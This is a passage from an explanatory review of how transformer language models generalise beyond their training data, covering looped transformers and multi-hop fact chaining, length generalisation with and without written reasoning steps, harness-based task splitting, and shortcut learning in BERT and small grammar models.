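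A looped transformer takes this idea further by running one block of layers several times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a four-layer block on data with the same design as Wang and colleagues'. The model failed on OOD chains when it ran the block once, which makes it an ordinary four-layer transformer. It learned them in about 7,000 epochs when it ran the block twice, and in about 2,000 when it ran the block four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as running the block twice, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained.

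The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training set, then generalised to ID chains, and OOD accuracy began to rise only when ID accuracy was nearly perfect. A researcher who stopped at the end of the second stage would have found a large, stable gap and could easily have mistaken it for a permanent one. Wang and colleagues stopped training their ordinary transformer after about 3,300 epochs, fewer than the two-pass looped model needed. The two cases differ in the evidence about where each model can store and use facts.

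Looping isn't always enough. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder split, with two groups of 500 entities that shared the same 50 relations but no entities. The model trained on all the single facts from both groups but only on chains from the first. A looped transformer scored 71.1% on new chains from the first group and 8.3% on chains from the second. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layer parameters scored below 20% on the first group and about 0% on the second.

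In Wang and colleagues' data, an entity with an OOD fact usually also appeared in many training chains through its other facts. Here the OOD entities never appeared in a chain. There were only two training chains per ID fact, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run, which may partly explain why even the ID score was low.

Fu and colleagues found that the looped model had trouble carrying the bridge from one pass to the next. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1, including on OOD chains. But the vector that carried the bridge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one the model normally uses to read that entity as a token (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated). The second pass therefore received the entity in an unfamiliar form.

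To test this, the researchers mixed the bridge's normal input vector into the internal vector between the two passes, without further training. When the normal vector made up a tenth of the mixture, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about half the mixture, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%. So the model already had nearly everything it needed to answer the questions, despite its low OOD score. DiscoLoop, their new architecture, builds a similar correction into every loop. It reached nearly 100% on both tests, and about 95% on OOD chains when the researchers wrote the facts as English sentences.

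In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models at a more practical scale, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, the looped models matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, both kinds of model stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at tasks that combine facts. This fits the results from the artificial worlds, where looping helped models use facts they had already learned.

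Looping also lets developers scale a model without adding parameters, by increasing the number of passes. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found in *Parcae* that, for a looped model of fixed size, the best way to use extra computation was to increase the number of loops and the amount of training data together.

### New facts after grokking

A model that has learned to chain facts in general should be able to do so with a fact it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on transformers with shared layers that had already grokked the task. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 of the old ones, and the two-hop questions that those old facts could answer.

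The models could use a new fact as the first step of a chain almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge but not the answer. To find the answer, they needed either another period of grokking or much more training data about the new facts. Sharing layers makes it possible to use a fact in either position, but evidently doesn't guarantee it. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found between passes might explain this, though He and colleagues did not test for it.

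The researchers also found a much faster method than training until the model grokked. The original training took about 1 million steps to reach stable OOD performance. When they added two-hop examples that paired each OOD fact with ID facts, in both positions, the model learned the same internal procedure within 300,000 steps and handled new facts just as well as the grokked model. With those examples added, the facts were no longer OOD in the original sense, but that may not matter to a developer who wants a model to use certain facts.

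With added examples that had the OOD facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the model no longer found the bridge in its middle layers, and afterwards it couldn't chain new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a general method.

All these experiments used models with shared layers, so they don't show how an ordinary transformer would handle new facts. According to Fu and colleagues, earlier work on two-hop reasoning found that a model can use a fact as a second step only if that fact was used as a second step in training.

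### Which new inputs the training data support

In these experiments, success depended on how a fact had appeared in training. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate from the training data alone which new inputs a model could answer by swapping parts that behave alike.

Suppose that a model trains on five answers about two people's relatives, and that the other cells of this table are missing from the training data:

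| | Birthplace | Profession | Car | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Oslo | chemist | Volvo | – |
| Ben's aunt | Oslo | chemist | – | – |

Nothing in the training data states that Ann's mother and Ben's aunt are the same person. But the two phrases share two contexts, birthplace and profession, and have the same answer in each. Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and have the same answer in all the contexts they share, so these phrases are functionally 2-equivalent.

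An input is in the *k-coverage* of the training data if a series of such swaps can turn it into a training example. "Ben's aunt's car" is in the 2-coverage because swapping "Ben's aunt" for "Ann's mother" gives a training example. It isn't in the 3-coverage because the two phrases share only two contexts. "Ben's aunt's employer" is outside the coverage because no swap leads to a training example. A higher k requires more evidence for each swap. Two people could both have been born in Oslo by chance, but they are less likely to match on five facts.

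The researchers tested this with artificial two-step tasks. Each input had three tokens. The first two determined a hidden intermediate result, which together with the third determined the answer. With 50 possible tokens and 10,000 training examples, a GPT-2-style model stayed at about 2% accuracy, the chance level, on inputs outside the coverage for all 50,000 passes through the data.

This result is weaker evidence against transformers than it may seem, because no method could have worked out the answers. The rules were random tables, and for inputs outside the coverage, at least one of the two table entries had never contributed to a training example. In Wang and colleagues' OOD test, by contrast, the training data contained both facts, so a person who had written them down could have answered every question.

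With 5,000 training examples, every ID test question was already in the 1-coverage, so a learner that needed only one shared context as evidence could have answered them all. The real model needed around 20,000 examples to do so, about a third of the roughly 61,000 possible ID inputs. At 10,000 examples, it learned questions with many shared contexts much faster than those with few, which lagged behind even after very long training.

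Chang and colleagues also proved how the amount of data needed for full ID accuracy grows with the number of possible tokens, n. Leaving out slowly changing factors, it is proportional to n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and k is the number of shared contexts that the learner requires. The exponent is 2 if one context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the learner requires more. In experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data requirement by about 4.8. For chains of three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58.

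The exponents were the same for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the amount of data needed grew just as steeply for the larger models. A larger model could still have needed less data than a small one, since needing half as much at every n would leave the exponent unchanged. But a large enough increase in the number of tokens would cancel out any advantage from size.

In one kind of task, the second token influenced the answer both directly and through the intermediate result. Two pairs of tokens with the same intermediate result were therefore interchangeable only if they also had the same second token. The model failed to reach full ID accuracy even with 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs in its training set, and using 1.5 billion parameters brought no significant improvement. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the model still represented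 the intermediate result differently for each second token.

Coverage describes what a model can do by swapping parts, but other kinds of generalisation can go further. Chang and colleagues used a different random table for each step, so their models could not apply what they had learned about one step to the other. In Wang and colleagues' world, both steps use the same collection of facts, which a looped model can exploit. The lesson about data is similar to that of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments in the previous section, where training had to combine the parts in enough different ways.

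### Two-step questions in pretrained models

Testing whether pretrained models chain facts is harder, because people outside the company may not know which facts appeared together in training. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, which considers only the two-hop questions where a model can correctly recall both facts and measures the share it still gets wrong. They found that the gap did not shrink with size in the GPT-3 family, and Wang and colleagues describe it as considerable across different models.

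Accuracy can rise considerably while the compositionality gap stays flat. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of them correctly, while a large model knows both for 80 and answers 48 of them correctly. The gap is 40% for both models. The large model answers 18 more questions correctly because it knows more facts, not because it is better at chaining them.

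A correct answer doesn't prove that a model chained two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

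Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models learned the facts but failed to chain two of them, though they could chain an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. This fits the idea that a fact has to appear in the right role during training, since pretraining is likely to present a well-known fact in many contexts, while a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to do the same for a new fact. It also means that tests on newly learned facts can underestimate how well a model chains facts from pretraining.

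In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) put the facts in the prompt instead, so the models didn't need to remember them. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to give Bob's birth year. The models had 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens, but none did reliably better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens were added.

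Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends adding examples of such reasoning to the pretraining data early on. Unlike most models people use, the models in the study had no training after pretraining.

The most capable models available at the start of 2026 could answer many two-hop questions directly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a new test from real facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The test avoids obvious associations between question and answer, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Two newer models did much better, especially with filler, which in this case meant the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

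| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. It doesn't add layers, so the model has no extra capacity for lookups that must happen one after another.

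The progress since GPT-4 is large, but it can't be credited to size alone. Developers don't publish the sizes or training data of these models, and Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The scores also count questions where the model may not know one of the facts, so they aren't compositionality gaps, and some of the improvement could come from better recall. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is much better at remembering award winners, who feature in many of the questions. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

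There is also a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high because the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service didn't return. Its written reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong.

When Greenblatt supplied the facts as tables in the prompt and repeated the problem several times, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step ones. So not all language models have the difficulty that Allen-Zhu found in models with 8 billion parameters, although the two tests differ in format and Claude had much more training after pretraining.

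Like Wang and colleagues' small transformer, these models do better when neither lookup depends on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when asked to add two numbers from separate facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Their scores dropped to 7.3% and 36.0% when they had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is known.

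## Problems longer than those in training

Chaining two facts takes two steps, but adding a column of figures or running a program can take hundreds, and a model's training data may contain only short examples. Length generalisation means success on problems longer than those in training. When a model has to answer immediately, neither more parameters nor more examples has helped much. When it writes out its steps, both can help, although errors still build up over a long problem.

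### Fine-tuning on short problems

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a problem's length as the number of changes applied in sequence to a starting state. The paper uses two tasks. In parity, the model has to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A person can do this for any length by reading from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. In variable assignment, the model gets a short program that sets and combines true-or-false variables, and has to give the final value.

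The researchers fine-tuned four models from Google's LaMDA family, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. The parity strings had 10 to 21 bits in training (an appendix gives 3 to 20) and up to 40 in the tests. The programs had lengths of 3 to 8 in training and up to 19 in the tests. All four models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond them. Model size made little difference, though the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

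In a further experiment, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% within the trained range and no better than guessing outside it, even though the test strings were no longer than those in training. The researchers think the models counted all the 1s at once and learned separately whether each total was even or odd, which would not have helped with a total they hadn't seen, such as 23.

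The number of lines was also a poor measure of length for the programs. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines did well on longer ones if their longest chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) extends this point to five papers that researchers often cite as evidence that reliability falls with length. It argues that accuracy in each paper fell with something other than the number of tokens, such as the number of facts to combine, but accepts that these quantities often grow with length in practice.

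Anil and colleagues found that the same model, trained on the same parity data to about the same ID loss, could do well or badly on longer strings depending on settings such as the learning rate. For text from a different source, by contrast, ID loss predicted OOD loss quite well. The sensitivity to settings on longer strings makes it harder to compare model sizes, since a lucky choice of settings could matter more than a large difference in parameter count.

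Fine-tuning the models to write out their steps didn't solve the problem either. For parity, the steps were the running answer after each bit. The models learned to produce them at the trained lengths but again failed on longer strings.

### Why length is hard for a transformer

One obstacle is how a transformer represents the order of its tokens, for example with a trained vector for each position or a trained adjustment to attention for each range of distances. If no training input has more than 21 bits, the parameters for greater positions or distances may have had no useful training. To test this, Anil and colleagues padded the inputs and the written steps with dummy tokens, so that every example had the same number of tokens and the bit needed for each step was always at a familiar distance. This helped, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings.

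Depth is another obstacle because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent operations before it answers. Some long problems can be solved in parallel. For example, a model could add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only one extra round when the list doubles. Many other problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

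Attention also becomes less focused in longer inputs. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the relevant token scores s points higher than each of n equally irrelevant tokens, its weight is

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 5, the relevant token gets 88% of the weight among 20 irrelevant tokens, 43% among 200 and 7% among 2,000. A head that works well on short inputs can therefore collect mostly irrelevant information from long ones. The errors Anil and colleagues observed fit this explanation. When a string was longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they did reliably for shorter strings. The researchers concluded that irrelevant tokens were the main cause.

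These obstacles can't explain every failure. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. For the list 5, 2, 7, 9, the answer is 3 (5, 7, 9). The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the OOD lists had 10. A second task was to count the possible paths along a row of open and blocked squares. The training rows had 20 or 40 squares and the OOD rows had 30.

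The OOD problems were therefore shorter than many of the training problems. They required no greater depth, had fewer irrelevant tokens, and placed numbers in positions that had appeared in training. Yet models that answered directly reached only about 30% OOD accuracy even with 10 million training examples, despite nearly perfect ID accuracy. They seem to have learned procedures tied to particular lengths, much like the totals the parity models learned.

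### Which tasks can extend to greater lengths

Short examples don't always determine the right answer for longer inputs. Two rules may agree on every string of up to 20 symbols but differ on some strings of 21. A learner that always chose the simplest rule consistent with its data would need examples long enough to rule out every simpler alternative. For some kinds of rule, an algorithm can calculate how long those examples must be. But theorists have proved that no algorithm can calculate a length that is always sufficient for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets inside brackets.

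Another theoretical approach to identifying which rules suit transformers uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for example, a program counts each and compares the two. The same program works at any length, and attention is well suited to this kind of counting. A C-RASP program can also copy a string if no token occurs twice, because the model can find its place the way an induction head does. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because comparing counts doesn't show whether a count is odd or even.

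Theorists have proved that, for an idealised learner, transformers can solve longer problems than those in training if the task has a suitable program. This fits Anil and colleagues' results on parity, and suggests that the choice of task can matter more than the number of parameters. But the theory isn't yet a reliable guide to real training. An earlier conjecture held that transformers would generalise to longer problems on any task with a short program in a related language, RASP-L. In experiments on hundreds of generated tasks, models often failed on longer problems even when the tasks had the shortest programs, although some of the failures occurred only because the model didn't stop writing at the right point.

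### Changing the position encoding or adding recurrence

Researchers have also tried to improve length generalisation without making models larger. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* (2024) notes that they have changed architectures, data formats and prompts, but that many of these methods are fragile and work only for particular problems in particular formats.

The position encoding can matter a lot in addition. In 2024, McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a code for its place within its own number, to help a model line up the digits to be added. During training, the codes started from a random point, so the model had already seen high codes when it got longer numbers. Transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy when adding 100-digit numbers. The method depends on knowing that digits in the same place belong together, so it doesn't carry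 over directly to tasks without such a structure.

Recurrence deals with the limit on depth because a looped transformer, which helped with chaining facts, can run the same layers more times for a longer problem. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that training with more loops, or allowing longer written reasoning during reinforcement learning, can keep improving OOD performance even after ID performance has levelled off. One explanation it offers is that, among solutions that fit the training data, a model that repeats a computation tends to learn ones that work better on other inputs. A developer who chose the number of loops from ID scores alone could therefore choose too few.

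### Writing out the steps

Written steps, or chain of thought, are another form of recurrence. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a longer answer lets it do more operations that each build on the last. But as the failed fine-tuning runs show, the model also has to learn steps that still work when the input gets longer.

Examples in the prompt were much more effective. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin that each person in a list either flips or leaves alone. They gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short examples, with the state of the coin written out after each person. Without fine-tuning, the model followed this pattern and answered far better than chance for lists of up to 20 people.

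Adding fine-tuning to the prompt examples further improved performance on the coin task. The error rate per step then stayed roughly constant, whereas it rose abruptly on long inputs for models fine-tuned without prompt examples. On variable assignment, the prompt examples made no significant difference to the fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that results were better on the coin task because the pretrained model could already do it well. Citing earlier work, they also say that prompting with written steps works better in larger models, but their own results on long coin problems come from only one model size.

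In Wang and colleagues' experiments, written steps greatly reduced the gap between familiar and unfamiliar lengths:

| Task and training data | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence, answers only | 97% | 14% | 83 points |
| Increasing subsequence, with steps | 99.5% | 75% | 24.5 points |
| Path counting, answers only | 83% | 21% | 62 points |
| Path counting, with steps | 100% | 81% | 19 points |

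The test was stricter for the models that wrote steps, because their intermediate results had to be right too. Their OOD accuracy also kept rising with more training data, while the answer-only models soon levelled off. But OOD accuracy fell when the training examples kept only 30% to 50% of the steps. Each full step repeated the parts of the problem that it needed, which kept the relevant tokens close together.

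The benefit of a larger model can also depend on whether it writes out its steps. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested models on three-step word problems with names that were not in the training data. When the models worked frame by frame, writing out each step, accuracy rose from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 47.8% at 33 million and 78.6% at 130 million. When they answered directly, it rose only from 0.5% to 1.2%. This experiment tested new names rather than longer problems, but anyone who tested only direct answers would have concluded that size hardly mattered.

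### More data for the same steps

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) measured how the gap changes with the amount of training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply a series of operations to a string of Greek letters, such as reversing it or doubling every letter. Each training problem had three operations. At every step, the model wrote out the current string and the remaining operations. The table shows averages over three training runs.

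| Training problems | Accuracy at 3 steps | Accuracy at 7 steps | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 170 | 91.9% | 58.7% | 33.2 points | 36% |
| about 330 | 95.3% | 65.9% | 29.5 points | 31% |
| about 830 | 98.1% | 80.4% | 17.7 points | 18% |
| 1,666 | 99.3% | 88.9% | 10.5 points | 11% |

Training on ten times as many short problems closed about two thirds of the gap, even though none of them had more than three steps. Each run went through its data three times, so runs with more data also made more updates. When the model trained on all 1,666 problems without written steps, its accuracy was 75.9% on three-step problems and 11.0% on seven-step problems, a gap of 65 points.

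Liang and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. Until a model makes a mistake, its written state is identical to the correct one, so the next step is a single step of the kind it trained on. The probability of making any mistake is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual steps. For ten steps with an error probability of 1% each, that is at most 10%. More training on short problems makes single steps more reliable and so reduces errors on long problems too.

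This reasoning assumes that the steps in long problems resemble those in short ones. If they don't, the bound needs an extra term for the difference. We can check the assumption by converting the accuracies into an average error rate per step. If each step fails with probability e and any failure ruins the answer, then

accuracy over n steps = (1 − e)^n

For the model trained on all 1,666 problems, the implied error rate per step is 0.2% in three-step problems, 0.9% in five-step, 1.7% in seven-step and 2.5% in nine-step. At a constant 0.2%, accuracy on nine-step problems would have been about 98%, but it was 79.3%. Individual steps were therefore less reliable in longer problems, probably because the model had to copy a longer list of remaining operations. Repeated doubling could also produce longer strings than those in training.

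Replacing some of the three-step training problems with five-step ones, while keeping the total number of steps at about 5,000, raised accuracy on nine-step problems from 79.3% to 90.4%. In a version of the experiment where one operation appeared only in single-step training problems, writing down only part of the state instead of all of it lowered average accuracy at seven steps from 85.4% to 67.6%.

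### How accuracy falls with length

A constant error rate per step makes accuracy fall exponentially with length. In Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, this pattern appears in five models that write long chains of thought. The models have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They had to add lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, work out parity, and find the item at a given place in a list. Each problem had from 2 to 500 elements, with 100 problems of each size. The researchers fitted the formula

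p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

where p(n) is the probability of solving a problem of size n, p₀ is the starting level for very small problems, and p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches for very large ones. The decay scale ν (nu) measures how slowly accuracy falls. A model with a larger ν can solve larger problems.

For addition, ν rose from 26.4 in the smallest model to 363.5 in the largest. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling ν takes about 2.7 times as many parameters.

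For brackets and parity, the better-fitting version of the formula gave much smaller exponents. At the recommended sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, the exponent was 0.07 for brackets and 0.25 for parity, and both intervals included zero. Doubling ν takes 16 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.25 and about 20,000 times as many with 0.07, so at 0.07 any practical experiment would appear to show no improvement. These estimates are uncertain partly because of the floor. On long bracket problems, the larger models were close to guessing, while the smaller ones often gave no answer and scored near zero.

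The study doesn't establish which lengths were in the models' training data, so it measures the effect of problem size more directly than it measures the ID–OOD gap. The exponents also may not hold for other sets of models, because the largest model started from a Llama model and the others from Qwen models, with different tokenizers. *Pixel is All You Need* offers some support for the general form of the result, since its errors per step also fell as a power of model size, which would make the decay scale grow as the same power. A curve fitted to its models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the error of one with 458 million to within the uncertainty.

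Exponential decay can make the gap between two lengths widen and then narrow as models grow. Suppose a short addition problem has 50 numbers and a long one has 200. For simplicity, let p₀ = 1 and p∞ = 0, and let ν start at 26.4 and grow with the exponent of 0.69. The last row extrapolates far beyond the models that Laber and colleagues tested.

| Parameters | ν | 50 numbers | 200 numbers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
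|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 | 15.0% | 0.1% | 15.0 points | over 99% |
| 7 billion | 76 | 52.0% | 7.3% | 44.7 points | 86% |
| 14 billion | 123 | 66.7% | 19.7% | 46.9 points | 70% |
| 32 billion | 218 | 79.5% | 40.0% | 39.5 points | 50% |
| 70 billion | 374 | 87.5% | 58.6% | 28.9 points | 33% |
| 700 billion | 1,833 | 97.3% | 89.7% | 7.6 points | 8% |

The smallest model fails on most problems of either length, so its gap is small. Growth first helps mainly with the short problems, which widens the gap, and then mainly with the long ones. For lengths n₁ and n₂, the absolute gap is largest when

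ν = (n₂ − n₁) / ln(n₂/n₁)

which is about 108 here, or roughly 12 billion parameters. Someone who tested only the models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters would find an almost constant gap of about 45 points and might take it for a plateau. The relative gap falls throughout. The absolute gap in Elshabrawy and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles also rose and then fell with size, although their largest model differed from the others in several ways.

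### Splitting a long task into short calls

Another approach is to avoid giving the model a long problem. A harness is a program that controls what text a language model receives and what happens to its output. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the harness stores a long prompt outside the model, much like a file on a computer. The model writes code to look through the prompt, divide it into pieces and call itself on each piece. The method can handle inputs up to about 100 times longer than the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once.

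*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) argues that this works because each call stays "locally in-distribution". Even if the whole task is much longer than any in training, each call contains a short piece of a familiar kind. The main model's steps on long tasks also closely resembled those in its successful training runs. After training only on short tasks, systems with a harness often did better on longer ones than the language model alone. According to MIT CSAIL, where Khattab works, an ordinary model trained to find two hidden items in a text fails when there are eight, while the recursive version "extrapolates perfectly on the tasks that we've tried".

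With the recursive harness, reward on the short training tasks closely matched reward on the longer ones, but it rose more slowly during training. The model without a harness often had a higher reward on the short tasks. The smaller gap with the harness may therefore come partly from lower reward on the short tasks.

The approach also worked in a reproduction by Ben Burtenshaw, who trained Qwen3-4B on inputs of 32,000 tokens and found that the skill carried over to inputs of 256,000 (described in Hurley, 2026, *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*). *Reasoning Cache* applies a related idea to a model's own reasoning. It replaces one long stretch of writing with repeated rounds that use the model's ability to summarise, and extends reasoning to about ten times the length used in training.

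Errors still accumulate when every call is familiar. If a task needs 100 calls, each call is right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the answer, the system succeeds only about 37% of the time. A harness can prevent the rise in errors per step that Liang and colleagues' model showed on longer problems, but longer tasks still require more reliable calls, which larger models or more training on short tasks could provide.

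The model also has to combine the pieces correctly. To count the emails that contain a link, it can count them in each piece and add the results. If it counts the people who sent emails this way, it will count someone twice if their emails appear in two pieces. Hurley tested whether training with a harness makes this mistake more likely, using 13 matched pairs of tasks and two seeds. The trained model double-counted no more often than the original model. But the estimated effect on accuracy changed from −8 to −46 percentage points when only the seed changed, so the experiment was too small to rule out the problem.

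## Shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small output layer. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one category of a test designed to catch shortcuts, their scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

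A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reason. If the shortcut and the real rule agree on every training example, they get the same training score, and an in-distribution test can't show which one a model has learned. It is then unclear why a larger model or longer training would replace the shortcut with the real rule, though this sometimes happens.

### One hundred models with the same score

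BERT's task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the first sentence usually implies the second when the second reuses its words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words.

This shortcut fails on the second test, HANS. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. HANS pairs sentences that share words in this way, and in half of the pairs the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A model that relied only on shared words would get all of those pairs wrong and all the others right, scoring 50%. HANS also targets two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. A model using it would assume that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". The other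 is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

| Shortcut | Mean accuracy where it works | Mean accuracy where it fails | Range where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 96% | 28% | 5% to 55% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 5% | 1% to 14% |
| Complete clause | 99% | 13% | 3% to 24% |

Average accuracy was 1% on passive sentences like the one about the doctor's pay. Guessing would get about half of these pairs right, so scores this far below 50% are evidence that the models were following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

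The category where scores ranged from 4% to 76% has sentences such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", which doesn't imply "The artists saw the manager". The standard deviation across runs was 18 points. With that much variation, the scores from one run of a small model and one run of a large model would differ by about 20 points on average even if size made no difference. Averaging ten runs of each model would reduce the expected difference to about 6 points. Many of the comparisons of model size in earlier sections rest on a single run per size.

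The variation is also likely an underestimate, because every run started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions and that the seed largely determines which one a run reaches. More recently, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three findings that looked publishable after single runs, including an apparent hard limit on what a model could learn. All three disappeared with ten or more seeds.

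### Grammar rules that appear late

Longer training can replace a shortcut with the real rule. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it can move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the right answer here. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The second rule is hierarchical because it depends on which clause contains which, while the first depends only on word order.

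Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers on sentences for which a shortcut and the hierarchical rule both worked, then tested them on sentences for which only the hierarchical rule did. Average OOD accuracy was under 40% when ID accuracy stopped improving, but rose to a little under 90% after 300,000 steps. On a second task, changing the tense of verbs, it rose from under 50% to a little under 80%. Earlier researchers had stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off and concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the hierarchical rule.

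Extra depth didn't have the same effect. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, with ten seeds per depth, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80% out-of-distribution accuracy. Models of intermediate depth did best, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never succeeded. Some of the earlier failures also came from models that were too shallow or too deep.

Whether a model learns the hierarchical rule depends on the training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) kept the question examples the same and changed only a second set of sentences, which the model had to copy. The result depended on whether the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing. When none did, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule, and when all did, most runs learned it. The copied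 sentences gave no information about how to form a question, but those with such a clause made it useful to keep track of clauses.

With a mixture of the two kinds of sentence, the result depended on the seed. ID accuracy was perfect and steady in every run, but in some runs OOD accuracy swung throughout training. In the runs where it settled, it ended at 0% or 100%. Averaging such runs can be misleading. If half learn one rule and half learn the other, the average gap is a steady 50 points, although no single run has a gap of that size.

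Qin and colleagues then varied how many sentence structures the copied sentences used. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had trained on but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the copied sentences had no clause in the middle, more variety among the remaining 1% made the models settle on the word-order rule instead.

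Qin and colleagues argue that the late change happens when some of the data favour one rule and some favour the other. If all the data favour the shortcut, nothing starts the change, however long training continues.

### In-context learning that fades

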